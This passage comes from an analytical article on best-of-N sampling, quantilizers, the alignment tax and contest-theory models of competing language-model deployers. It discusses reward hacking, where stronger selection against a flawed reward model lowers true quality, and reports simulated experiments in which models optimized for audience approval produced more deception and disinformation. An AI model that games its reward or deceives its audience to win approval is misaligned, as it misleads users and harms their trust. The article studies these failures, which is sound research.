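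In a more controlled test, they generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and reversed the proxy's ranking among the best ones. When the reversal affected only the top 5%, a well-tuned soft best-of-N got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50. The chance that the best of N answers comes from the top 5% is 1 − 0.95^N, which is 92% at N = 50. An error limited to the top 5% of answers can therefore affect nearly every answer the deployer returns.

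Experiments on questions with known correct answers don't need a gold model. Huang and colleagues drew 8,192 answers per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and used four reward models to select among them. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model. MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and they used its mathematics and chemistry parts. MATH contains competition problems.

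| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

The margins of error are about one point for GSM8K and four to six points for the other two tests, so the MMLU loss with OASST is barely distinguishable from no change. The loss on GSM8K is clear. Accuracy with OASST first rose above the base model's, then declined as N grew. At the same N, two of the other reward models brought gains of 12% or more. Whether a sample count of 8,192 is safe therefore depends on the reward model. The reward model's size is not a reliable guide, since the 3-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on two of the three tests.

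Yu and colleagues found a larger decline at a much smaller N. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to write up to 512 answers per question and OASST to select among them. GSM8K accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. Accuracy fell from a peak of 11.5% to 8.5% on MATH-500, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. GSM8K accuracy also rose and then fell with two small reward models from the newer Skywork V2 series.

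Some of this drop may come from formatting. The GSM8K prompt requires the final number in a fixed format, and the wrong laundry answer, which the reward model ranked first, did not use that format. A strict grader would reject an answer in the wrong format even if the reasoning were sound, so the figures may overstate how much reasoning got worse. Selecting such an answer is still a failure, because the user asked for that format.

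Average accuracy can also rise while quality falls sharply on some questions. Yano and colleagues found the conditions for eventual decline in 71% of the cases they examined. These conditions are a higher mean for correct answers and a wider spread for incorrect ones. Overall accuracy nevertheless kept rising up to N = 8,192. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, it was 32.6% at N = 32, 35.1% at N = 256 and 37.3% at N = 8,192. On the problems where reward hacking occurred, accuracy was 15.8%, 16.3% and 3.7% at the same values of N.

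A fall in the group that showed hacking is unsurprising, because the problems were sorted by whether they showed it. But the comparison shows that a deployer who watches only the average could keep raising N without noticing the losses. The average can still rise because the crossover for many problems may lie beyond 8,192 samples, and because real scores need not follow the normal curve far into the tail.

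### Tests that accept some wrong answers

For computer code, a deployer can run unit tests, which check a program's output on chosen inputs, and return the first program that passes. A faulty program can pass if the tests miss its fault. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argued in *Inference Scaling fLaws* that resampling cannot remove these false positives, and that accuracy therefore has a ceiling that no amount of computation can raise.

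Suppose that each attempt is correct with probability p, that correct programs always pass, and that wrong ones pass with probability f. The share of passing programs that are correct is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f).

This expression does not depend on the number of attempts. With f = 0.05, 83% of passing programs are correct when p = 0.2, but only 29% are correct when p = 0.02. More attempts raise the chance that some program passes, but not the chance that a passing program is correct.

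On a single problem, this produces a plateau, not a decline. Across many problems, extra attempts can do net harm if delivering a wrong program is worse than delivering none. Suppose that half the problems have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.01, with f = 0.05 for both. After ten attempts, the software has found a passing program for more than 99.9% of the easier problems, so almost all further attempts go to the harder ones, where 83% of passing programs are wrong. If a wrong program harms the user as much as a correct one helps, the deployer should stop early and report failure on the remaining problems. Continuing would still raise the score on a benchmark that doesn't penalize wrong answers.

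### Two meanings of "safe"

A deployer may call an optimization strength safe because it is below the quality peak, so stronger optimization still improves the average answer. "Safe" can also mean that harmful answers, such as dangerous medical advice or code with a hidden vulnerability, remain rare.

Best-of-N can multiply the probability of any answer by at most N, which limits how much it can increase rare harms. The argument behind the bound from Huang and colleagues uses this fact, and the same limit applies to soft best-of-N. If a harmful answer has a base probability of one in a million, a service that returns ten million answers a day delivers it about 10 times a day without selection and at most 640 times with N = 64. Exact tilting with proxy rewards between 0 and 1 can multiply an answer's probability by at most exp(λ), or about 148 at λ = 5.

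The harmful answer becomes likelier only if its score is high enough. The best-of-N density, N × x^(N−1), exceeds 1 only near the top of the range. With N = 16, answers above roughly the 83rd percentile become likelier and the rest become rarer. An answer at the median becomes about 2,000 times rarer. Selection therefore reduces harms that the reward model scores low, but makes those it wrongly scores near the top more common.

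Best-of-N sampling can make a rare harmful answer up to N times more likely even while average quality is still improving. Suppose that average quality improves up to N = 1,000, and that the reward model gives its highest score to a harmful answer with a one-in-a-million probability under the base model. At N = 1,000, that probability rises to almost one in a thousand. Even if the answer's true reward is 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, it lowers the average by no more than 0.001, which ordinary quality measurements would probably miss. KL divergence from the base model may not reveal the problem either, because it is also an average over answers, and it is at most 5.9 nats for best-of-1,000.

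A poor reward model may lower average quality even at N = 2, where selection can at most double the probability of any harmful answer.

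## The argument that mild optimization cannot compete

A deployer who knows roughly where quality starts to fall can set N or λ below that point. But competition may push the deployer to raise it, because a rival can optimize harder and attract the deployer's customers. This worry began with proposals to limit very powerful AI systems, and only part of it applies to choosing among a language model's answers.

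### Quantilizers

*Mild optimization*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, illustrates the goal with an AI system whose task is to paint one car pink. The system should paint the car and stop. A maximizer would keep going, because more resources can always raise the probability of success slightly, say from 0.999 to 0.9999.

Asking only for a good-enough result does not rule out extreme optimization. If any plan with a 95% chance of success is acceptable, so is an extreme plan with a 99.999999% chance. Similarly, a deployer who promises only that every language model answer will score above 0.8 can still return the highest-scoring answer every time.

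Jessica Taylor's quantilizer closes the loophole by choosing at random. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, describes a procedure that ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility, then draws one at random from the top n%. For a language model, the base model supplies the distribution and the proxy reward determines the ranking. If n is 10, each answer in the top 10% becomes ten times as likely as it was under the base model, and the other answers are never chosen.

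The guarantee holds even if no one knows which answers are harmful. No answer becomes more than ten times as likely as under the base model, so the expected harm is at most ten times what the base model would cause. For the top 1%, the factor is 100. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. Any single answer might be the harmful one, so every answer needs the same cap on how many times its probability is multiplied. Expected utility is highest when the highest-scoring answers are raised to that cap until they account for all the probability.

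A quantilizer that draws from the top 1/M of answers has an average proxy percentile of 1 − 1/(2M). With M = 8.5 the average is 94.1%, the same as for best-of-16. But best-of-16 can multiply the probability of a harmful answer by up to 16, while the quantilizer can multiply it by at most 8.5.

### The alignment tax

The case against mild optimization usually starts from the alignment tax, the extra cost of making an AI system behave as intended. In the worst case, according to LessWrong's page *Alignment tax*, a system loses all its performance when developers align it. The page lists two ways of dealing with the tax, which it attributes to the researcher Paul Christiano. Companies and governments can accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of training data, developers will more readily adopt safety techniques that are simple to implement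 and reduce capability only slightly.

According to this argument, the most valuable answers are rare under the base model, so a deployer who limits the search will often miss them. Customers compare products and can switch easily, so even slightly worse answers can lose the sale. Nobody enforces a common limit, which leaves competitors free to optimize more strongly. A deployer who stops at the safe strength therefore loses customers or abandons the limit, and in both cases the market ends up with strong optimization.

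The argument depends on what deployers compete over. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes performance (how well a system does the relevant tasks), cost (how cheap it is to build and run) and date (how soon it is ready). Limiting N in best-of-N sampling causes no delay, because the deployer only has to change a number. It also saves money, since best-of-16 generates a quarter as many answers as best-of-64. The argument therefore has to be about performance, and it holds only if customers value the last few points of quality more than the saving.

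The tax from capping N differs from most alignment taxes because the deployer cannot make up the lost performance by drawing more samples. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay by an OpenAI researcher, measures a performance tax by the extra computation needed to make up the loss. If an aligned model has to run best-of-2 on every task to keep up, the tax is 100%. A deployer who has capped N has to spend the money on a better base model or reward model instead.

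The same essay suggests that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive, because customers who use a model through an API can easily switch to another. Its example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more conservative safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption. The essay acknowledges that this is only a correlation, as the products differed in other ways. The 10% figure also refers to being more expensive than competitors, whereas using a low N makes a model cheaper to run.

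Most measurements of the tax come from training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets and found that larger safety gains came with larger losses in general ability. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* notes that alignment training sometimes improves benchmark results. Neither finding shows how much limiting N or λ reduces performance.

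Kokotajlo raises the worry that AI systems with fewer scruples will outcompete aligned ones, but adds that the gains from cutting ethical corners may be small. Small gains would decide the outcome only if competition over cost and performance were extremely intense. The gain from stronger optimization depends on how rare good answers are and how customers judge them.

### When good answers are rare

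Moderate sampling works well when the base model has about a one in ten chance of giving a correct answer, but hardly at all when the chance is about one in a thousand.

| Probability of a correct answer | Chance that 16 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 29,956 |

A more sophisticated form of mild selection does not avoid the problem. If the base model gives an answer with probability 0.001, any method that returns it 95% of the time must make it 950 times more likely and move the output distribution at least 6.4 nats from the base model's. A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% can return that answer at most 1% of the time. A cap that allows an answer to become 950 times more likely also allows the same increase for a harmful answer with an equally high score.

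A better base model can achieve the same result without more selection. If training raises p from 0.001 to 0.17, 16 samples are enough for a 95% chance. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* illustrates how much a better starting point can matter. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, human judges preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The essay predicts that most customers would still prefer InstructGPT to a base model of similar size that used much more computation per answer. However, InstructGPT's advantage came partly from training against a reward model, so some of the optimization had happened earlier.

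A rival can also improve its base model and then search harder, but the extra search adds less as p rises. At p = 0.17, unlimited search with a perfect selector adds only five percentage points to what 16 samples achieve. Customers may then move on to harder tasks, where p is small again, so a better base model reduces the pressure on any given task but does not remove it from the market.

A new base model also makes the old safety limit unreliable. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a paper on imperfect checkers, recommends remeasuring the error rates of automated verification used for safety decisions whenever the answering model changes. A reward model that rarely erred on the old model's answers may err often on the new one's, and the highest safe N may then be lower.

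### Search with an exact checker

Heavy search helps find rare correct answers only if something can recognize them. With an exact checker, a deployer can draw answers until one passes, which takes 1,000 draws on average when each draw passes with probability p = 0.001. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) limits its claim for repeated sampling to answers that can be checked. The results from Yano and colleagues fit this pattern, since accuracy often lagged behind coverage when a reward model selected the answer.

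The rarer the correct answer, the more reliable the checker must be. Suppose that p = 0.001 and that the checker passes every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. Then only 9% of passing answers are correct. To raise that share to 91%, the checker must pass no more than one wrong answer in 10,000. So if valuable answers are rare, deployers have a reason to search heavily mainly where they have an almost exact checker, which is also where harder search is safest.

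Heavy search of this kind can be a form of quantilization. When a deployer returns the first answer that passes an exact checker, the result is a random draw from the base model's correct answers, which makes the process a quantilizer whose top fraction equals the model's success rate. If 1% of the correct programs that the base model writes contain a hidden vulnerability, 1% of the delivered programs will contain one, however many draws each takes. That rate could rise if the deployer keeps searching for the fastest or shortest passing program, because the vulnerable programs may be faster or shorter.

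Exact checkers are available for fewer tasks in deployment than on benchmarks. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) sorts its test domains by how researchers can check the answers: symbolically in competition mathematics, by running the program in coding, with a solver in engineering, and by meaning in healthcare. The symbolic check compares the final result with a known answer, which a deployer does not have for a customer's new question. Formal proof verifiers and unit tests need no answer key, although unit tests can miss faults. There is no comparable checker for advice on a patient's symptoms.

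### When an answer only has to win a comparison

The other main premise is that customers choose by relative preference, so an answer only has to beat the alternative to win a sale, even if it is neither rare nor excellent. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) studies selection with this goal. It measures a method by its true win rate, which is the chance that the method's answer has a higher true reward than a new answer from the base model, with ties counting half.

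They measure the reward model the same way, by its pairwise error ε, the rate at which it ranks two base-model answers differently from the true reward. Calling a tie a win, or the reverse, counts as half an error. Like best-of-N, ε depends only on how the scores rank the answers, unlike the average squared error that Huang and colleagues used.

Sriraman and Block then compare best-of-N with any target distribution over answers that the base model can produce. Apart from a constant factor, its win rate falls short of the target's by at most

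N × ε × ln(1/ε) + E(N / ln(1/ε)).

Here E(M) is the part of the target's probability that exceeds M times the base model's probability. As in the bound from Huang and colleagues, the error term grows with N and the other term shrinks.

They also prove that any method that selects from samples using the reward model will in some cases have a shortfall of at least a constant times the smallest possible value of M × ε + E(M). With the right N, the guarantee for best-of-N matches this limit except for the logarithm, so no other such method can have a much better worst case. Another result is that even with a perfect reward model, matching a target that makes some answers M times likelier can require roughly M samples, which agrees with the calculation for rare answers.

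These theorems give a deployer who wants to win comparisons a reason to choose best-of-N, but not a reason to keep increasing N. One lemma, which has no unknown constants, shows that if a method increases no answer's probability by more than a factor of M, its true win rate differs from its proxy win rate by at most M × ε. When scores don't tie, best-of-N therefore has a true win rate of at least N/(N+1) − N × ε. This lower bound is highest near N = 1/√ε − 1. For a quantilizer that draws from the top 1/M, the lower bound is 1 − 1/(2M) − M × ε.

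| Pairwise error (ε) | N with the best guarantee | Guaranteed win rate of best-of-N | Quantilizer's best top fraction | Guaranteed win rate of the quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 46.7% | 45% | 55.3% |
| 1% | 9 | 81.0% | 14% | 85.9% |
| 0.1% | 31 | 93.8% | 4.5% | 95.5% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 98.0% | 1.4% | 98.6% |

These figures assume the worst possible placement of errors, and with a real reward model the best N may be much larger. But results close to the bound are possible. Suppose the reward model ranks every answer correctly except the worst 0.5%, which it places at the top. It still orders 99% of pairs correctly. Best-of-N's true win rate peaks at 87% near N = 14. At N = 500, it falls to about 8% because best-of-N returns one of those worst answers 92% of the time. A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% returns one of them 5% of the time and wins about 90% of comparisons.

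Sriraman and Block's own remedy for reward hacking is such a quantilizer. They derive it by adding a penalty for making answers more than M times likelier than the base model does. The best distribution under that penalty is the base model restricted to its top 1/M of answers by score. In practice, the deployer draws N answers and returns one at random from the highest-scoring N/M, rounded up. Extra samples make the selection more precise without making it stronger. The deployer still has to choose M, and they expect best-of-N to remain dominant wherever steady improvement with N isn't required.

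Huang and colleagues proposed another regularized method, which penalizes a different measure of distance from the base model, the χ² divergence. This divergence averages the squared relative change in each answer's probability. Sriraman and Block prove that the method's shortfall in win rate can be arbitrarily many times larger than the quantilizer's, even when both methods are tuned. They constructed cases for the proof, so the result does not show how often the χ² method would lose on real prompts, but it does show that mild methods are not all equally competitive.

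A win rate against the base model is a weak test of the market argument, because a customer may be comparing two products that both optimize their outputs. Sriraman and Block extend their bound to other opponents, but the error term is then multiplied by the largest ratio between the opponent's probability of giving an answer and the base model's. If a rival runs best-of-64 on the same base model, that ratio can be 64, so the bound guarantees little.

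Win rates also don't measure how bad a losing answer is, since a slightly clumsy answer and a dangerous one each count as one lost comparison. Sriraman and Block give another construction in which the pairwise error shrinks toward zero while the loss in expected true reward grows without limit. If buyers reward only win rate, rare disasters barely lower a deployer's score.

### Failures that customers can see

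Disasters that the win rate does not capture can be expensive. Suppose a deployer raises N from 16 to 64. The proxy win rate against the base model rises from 94.1% to 98.5%, or about 43 more wins per 1,000 answers. If the base model gives a scandalous answer once in 100,000 tries and the reward model gives it the top score, the change also adds about 0.5 scandalous answers per 1,000. Raising N then loses money if one scandal costs more than about 90 extra wins are worth.

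A deployer has to make this calculation before any scandal has happened. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, an essay on LessWrong, suggests that YouTube, Microsoft and Amazon probably wish they had been more cautious, if only to avoid the bad publicity. It argues that the danger of losing to a faster rival and the possibility that the precautions will prove unnecessary are more salient at the time of the decision. The essay offers no measurements, so it supports the claim that both pressures exist but doesn't show which is stronger. Bad publicity also deters only failures that somebody notices and traces to the deployer.

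### Building a mild optimizer that performs well

Some supporters of mild optimization reply that it need not be much weaker than the alternative. They would set the optimization strength according to how reliable the proxy is, as in the table of guarantees. A deployer who improves the reward model could then optimize harder without more risk, so investment in safety would also improve performance.

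They also argue that standard training methods can produce such a system. The tilt from the first section becomes a quantilizer if a two-valued score, 1 above the cut-off and 0 below it, replaces the proxy reward. With the cut-off at the top 10% and λ = 10, more than 99.9% of the tilted probability lies above the cut-off, in the same proportions as under the base model. Training that rewards the score and penalizes KL divergence targets exactly this distribution. The selection is mild despite the high λ, because outputs further above the cut-off score no higher.

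In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, a researcher who worked on a related proposal for risk-averse AI systems said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. The problem is small for a deployer who selects among finished answers, since drawing 64 answers and returning one of the top eight takes a few lines of code. It is harder for a system that acts over many steps.

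MIRI had already reported that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If software keeps the top half of the options at each of 20 steps, it can make a complete sequence about a million times as likely. To limit the total factor to 100, it could discard only the bottom 21% at each step. Planning over whole sequences would give better results within the same limit, but it takes more computation. A rival who ignores the limit avoids that extra computation, so on long tasks mild optimization may require more computation as well as perform worse.

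The limit is also easy to change. *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* presents the adjustable percentage as an advantage, since users can choose a more effective but riskier setting or a safer but less effective one. A deployer that loses a few customers to competitors can use the same flexibility to move from the top 10% to the top 5%, and then to the top 2%. Each change roughly doubles the worst-case harm and improves the average percentile by less than the one before.

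### Where the argument holds

The argument is weak for everyday questions and routine drafting. The base model often produces a good answer, and a few samples usually include one. A quantilizer that samples from the top 10% of outputs wins 95% of comparisons with the base model when they are scored by proxy reward. A maximizer can raise that win rate by at most five points, and if the reward model is faulty, its answers can be worse than the quantilizer's.

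The argument is strongest for formal proofs and other problems where correct solutions are rare but an exact checker can confirm them. A deployer limited to 16 samples would fail on most of these problems while a rival without the limit solved them. But the limit would also serve little purpose, since extra search cannot make a wrong proof pass and could do harm only through qualities that the checker does not test.

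The most troublesome tasks are those where solutions are rare, the check is imperfect, and errors appear late. A difficult program may pass an incomplete set of tests and fail months later, and an engineering design may satisfy a solver that omits one way the part can break. Heavy search finds more solutions that pass, including more that pass wrongly, and the customer sees only that they pass when buying. A careful deployer who returns fewer passing solutions looks worse until the failures appear, and may have lost the customer by then.

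## What a deployer gains by optimizing harder than a rival

Going from 64 samples to 128 raises a deployer's proxy win rate against the base model by less than one percentage point, but raises its proxy win rate against a rival still using 64 from one half to two thirds. A customer choosing between the two products compares them with each other, and in that comparison the gain from doubling is the same however many samples both deployers started with.

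### Best-of-M against best-of-N

Suppose that two deployers run the same base model, that one draws M answers and the other N, and that a judge ranks answers exactly as the proxy reward does. Put all M + N answers in one pool. They are independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the best in the pool, and whoever drew the best one wins. The deployer with M samples therefore wins with probability

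M/(M+N).

The same formula appears in the economics of contests. *Microfounded Contest Design* (Kirkegaard, 2020) describes a "best-shot model" in which each firm enters its best idea and wins with a probability proportional to how many ideas it had. Applying this to language models is an illustration, not a finding about real products. If the rival draws only one answer, the formula reduces to the win rate against the base model, and Beirami and colleagues write that best-of-N then has "n-to-1 chances of winning".

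| Change in samples | Rise in win rate against the base model (percentage points) | Win rate against a rival who did not change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 16.7 | 66.7% |
| 16 to 32 | 2.9 | 66.7% |
| 64 to 128 | 0.8 | 66.7% |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.05 | 66.7% |

The same result holds for Elo ratings, which come from chess and are now also used to rank language models. A lead of D points corresponds to winning odds of 10^(D/400) to 1. Best-of-M has odds of M to N against best-of-N, so its lead is 400 × log₁₀(M/N) points. Each doubling of M adds about 120 points, whether it starts from 1 sample or 1,000.

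For strong tilts on the percentile scale, the win probability is close to λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂), so using twice a rival's λ also wins about two thirds of comparisons. A quantilizer gains even more from halving its cut-off, since one that draws from the top 5% beats one that draws from the top 10% in 75% of comparisons. Competition weakens the earlier case for mild optimization, because the top-10% quantilizer wins 95% of comparisons with the base model but loses 85% of comparisons with best-of-64.

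Ties reduce the advantage of optimizing harder. In the sky example, best-of-64 and best-of-128 both return the essay most of the time. If a tie counts as half a win, as in Sriraman and Block, best-of-128 has a win rate of only 52% against best-of-64.

The two deployers may also have different base models. Kirkegaard notes that if one contestant's draws are better, M/(M+N) is only a lower bound on that contestant's chance of winning. Suppose each answer from the better model is as good as the best of four from the other. The deployer with the better model then wins with probability 4M/(4M+N), and the rival must draw four times as many samples as that deployer to have an even chance.

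### Judges who miss small differences

A judge who follows the proxy half the time and otherwise picks at random gives the deployer with twice the samples 58% of the wins instead of 67%. Contest theorists usually describe such noise with an exponent, µ, which changes the win probability to

M^µ / (M^µ + N^µ).

Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya explain in *Contest Functions* that as µ approaches 0, the contest becomes a lottery in which effort makes no difference, and as µ grows without limit, the contestant who exerts more effort always wins. With µ = 0.5, a deployer that draws twice as many samples as its rival wins 59% of comparisons, an advantage of 60 Elo points. This advantage is smaller than before but still the same at every N.

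A more realistic judge might misread each answer's score by a random amount. Suppose scores are normally distributed and the judge's error on each answer has the same standard deviation as the scores. A deployer that draws 128 samples against a rival's 64 then wins about 56% of comparisons, and one that draws 2,000 against a rival's 1,000 wins about 55%. The advantage shrinks very slowly as N grows.

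The advantage disappears much faster if the judge is indifferent between two very good answers. Jia and colleagues discuss contests that end in a draw when the difference in performance falls below a threshold. Suppose a customer notices a difference only when two answers are more than one percentile point apart, and otherwise picks at random. A deployer that draws twice as many samples as its rival then wins 66% of comparisons when the rival draws 16, 63% when it draws 64 and 52% when it draws 256. When the rival draws 1,000, the deployer wins barely more than half, because nearly all the answers from both deployers fall within the top percentile.

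The incentive therefore depends on whether customers keep noticing improvements near the top of the range. A buyer who compares products on many prompts can detect differences too small to see in a single comparison. If the deployer that optimizes harder wins two thirds of comparisons, a buyer who tests both products on 100 prompts and picks the overall winner will choose that deployer more than 99.9% of the time. Even with a 56% win rate, the buyer will choose it nearly nine times out of ten.

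### How many samples two rivals will draw

Samples cost money, so neither deployer will raise N forever, and contest theory predicts where they will stop. In *The theory of contests*, Corchón credits the exponent formula to Tullock (1980). The formula has since become a standard model of lobbying, litigation and other contests for a prize. The prices in the following application to sampling are invented.

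Two deployers answer every query, and the better answer earns its deployer V. Each sample costs c. A deployer who draws M samples against a rival's N expects a profit of

V × M/(M+N) − c × M.

One more sample is worth buying as long as the extra chance of winning is worth more than c. The marginal gain is V × N/(M+N)², and setting this equal to c with M = N gives

N = V/(4c).

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither deployer can gain by changing N alone. If V is 2 cents and c is 0.02 cents, both deployers settle at 25 samples. If c falls to 0.002 cents, they settle at 250. In both cases, each deployer gets half the market, spends 0.5 cents per query on samples and keeps 0.5 cents. Cheaper sampling doesn't increase their profit, because they spend the whole saving on more samples. If both agreed to draw only one answer, each would still get half the market and keep almost a cent.

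An agreement of this kind is hard to keep. Suppose one deployer stops at 10 samples for safety. At the higher sample cost, the rival's best reply is 22 samples, which leaves the cautious deployer with 31% of the market and a profit of about 0.4 cents. At the lower cost, the best reply is 90 samples, and the cautious deployer keeps only 10% of the market and less than 0.2 cents. A deployer can therefore better afford to act alone when samples are expensive.

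Deployers draw fewer samples when the judge is noisy. In Corchón's survey, the equilibrium effort for n equal contestants is µ(n−1)V/(n²c) when the exponent µ is at most 1. With two deployers and µ = 0.5, each draws 12 or 13 samples instead of the earlier 25. A tenfold fall in the cost c still raises the number of samples N tenfold.

A deployer that pays less per sample than its rival draws more samples and wins more queries. Fullerton and McAfee (1996), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, solve the same contest for firms with different research costs. If one deployer pays 0.002 cents per sample and the other pays 0.02 cents, then by their formula the first draws 83 samples, the second draws 8, and the first wins 91% of queries. They also show that high-cost firms drop out. For example, if two deployers pay the same amount per sample, a third that pays at least twice as much will not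 draw any.

Fullerton and McAfee find that equal rivals stop searching if everyone knows that one of them already holds an entry above the percentile e^(−c/V). If a sample costs c = 0.02 cents and winning is worth V = 2 cents, that is the 99.0th percentile. A new sample would beat the existing answer only 1% of the time, and a 1% chance of 2 cents is worth 0.02 cents, the same as the sample's cost. At the lower cost, the cut-off rises to the 99.9th percentile. But deployers rarely know how good a rival's answer to a particular query is, so this limit probably matters little in practice.

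### What happens when quality starts to fall

So far, the judge's ratings have matched the proxy reward. Near the hacking threshold, a deployer's best N depends on whether customers respond to the proxy reward or the true reward.

In a toy example from Khalaf and colleagues, average true reward rises from 0.19 for a single answer to a peak of 0.68 with 12 or 13 samples. Let q(N) be the average true reward of best-of-N. If customers can see true quality and divide their queries in proportion to it, a deployer that draws M samples against a rival's N gets a market share of q(M)/(q(M)+q(N)). Two equal rivals each stop adding samples when one more would raise q by a fraction 4c/V. If customers judge by the proxy score instead, the earlier formula applies.

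| Cost per sample | N if customers see true quality | True reward | N if customers judge as the proxy does | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 cents | 7 | 0.63 | 25 | 0.60 |
| 0.002 cents | 11 | 0.68 | 250 | 0.12 |

Customers who see true quality keep both deployers below the threshold. Past the peak, another sample would cost money and lose customers, so neither deployer would raise N above 13 even if sampling were free. Cheaper sampling helps these customers because it lets the deployers move closer to the peak.

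When customers share the proxy's errors, the deployers have no competitive reason to stop optimizing at the threshold. At the lower cost, both deployers return answers worse than a single random draw from the base model, and each still gets half the market. A deployer who went back to 12 samples would produce much better answers but win only 5% of comparisons.

Real customers will notice some errors and miss others. Suppose half of them respond to true quality and half to the proxy score. At the lower cost, the deployers settle at about 50 samples, roughly four times the threshold, and true reward falls to 0.43. The customers who respond to true quality reduce N from 250, but not to a safe level, because each extra sample beyond the peak loses some of them and gains a larger number of the others.

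*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) provides experimental evidence for the case where the audience misses or tolerates the errors. El and Zou optimized language models to win over simulated audiences in three settings.

| Setting | Competitive gain | Accompanying harm |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Election campaigns | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
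| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

In each setting, a modest competitive gain came with a proportionally larger rise in harm. The percentages don't show how common the harm was at the start, so disinformation could have nearly tripled from a small base. The audiences were also simulated, and real buyers might punish a deception they later discover. The results do show that optimizing for an audience's approval can reduce honesty without anyone intending it.

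*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) describes how competition can benefit a user who consults several AI providers, even if none of them has the user's interests as its goal. If some weighted average of the providers' goals comes close to the user's own, strategic competition can benefit the user as much as a perfectly aligned model would. For example, one deployer's reward model might overvalue long answers and another's short ones, so their errors could cancel. But if every deployer's reward model overvalues confident answers, no weighted average removes the error. Competition therefore protects users only to the extent that deployers make different mistakes and users consult more than one of them.

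With an exact checker, there is no hacking threshold, because more samples can only raise the chance of finding a correct answer. The competitive pressure also fades once both deployers usually succeed. If each sample is correct with probability 0.05 and all correct answers are equally good, a deployer drawing 32 samples wins 62% of comparisons against a rival drawing 16, counting ties as half. With 128 samples against 64, it wins only 52%, since both deployers solve nearly every problem. The pressure lasts longer on harder problems. If the probability is 0.001, a deployer drawing 32 samples is about twice as likely as a rival drawing 16 to be the only one to solve a problem, so both have a reason to draw many more samples.

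### When customers pay for the extra samples

The contest above assumes that deployers pay for their own samples. But many API customers pay for every token the model generates, including hidden tokens in answers that the software discards. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that this arrangement can push N too high even when customers judge quality correctly.

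In their model, each deployer chooses how much computation to use on a given type of task, such as the number of samples in best-of-N. More computation raises the quality, price and cost of the answer. The value to a user is quality, expressed in money, minus price. A deployer's profit is its market share times the difference between price and cost. Fully rational users choose the deployer that offers the most value. Less rational users choose at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with value.

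In a small example, a user values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02, and deployers charge 25% more than their costs. The leading deployer can reach 70% accuracy at a cost of $0.25 or 90% at a cost of $1. After subtracting the price, the user's net benefit is about $1.09 in the cheap mode and $0.55 in the expensive one. The only competitor can offer a net benefit of at most about $0.38, so the user chooses the leader in either case. The leader earns about $0.06 in the cheap mode and $0.25 in the expensive one, so it chooses the expensive one. This reduces the combined benefit to user and deployer from $1.15 to $0.80.

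Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that a market of this kind always has an equilibrium, and that deployers reach it in a finite number of steps if they take turns making profitable changes. If users are fully rational, the deployer that can offer the most value serves every query. That deployer uses as much computation as it can while still offering users more value than any competitor could. The same is true if users are sufficiently but not perfectly rational.

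They then simulated a market on GSM8K, a set of elementary-school math word problems. Nine deployers each ran a different Llama or Qwen model with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. Each could draw 1, 2, 4 or more answers, up to 64, and the reward model ArmoRM selected one. The simulation used measured accuracies and token counts, market prices for tokens and a 25% markup, and it assumed that each percentage point of accuracy was worth 0.8 cents to users. The deployers took turns adjusting their sample counts and reached an equilibrium after 44 steps.

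Artola Velasco and colleagues measure the waste with the price of anarchy, which is the highest total benefit that any choice of sample counts could achieve divided by the benefit at equilibrium. It was 1.19, so competition wasted 16% of the achievable benefit. In a second market, where three deployers offered reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and chose among five levels of reasoning length, the loss was only about 0.6%. One model in that market offered more value than the others at every level. The loss therefore varies greatly with the models and the choices available to deployers.

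### Paying for quality through an auction

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose an auction as a remedy. A user submits sample queries to a platform, and each deployer bids a quality and a price. The platform picks the bid with the highest value, defined as quality minus price. The user pays the winner an amount equal to its quality minus the second-best bid's value.

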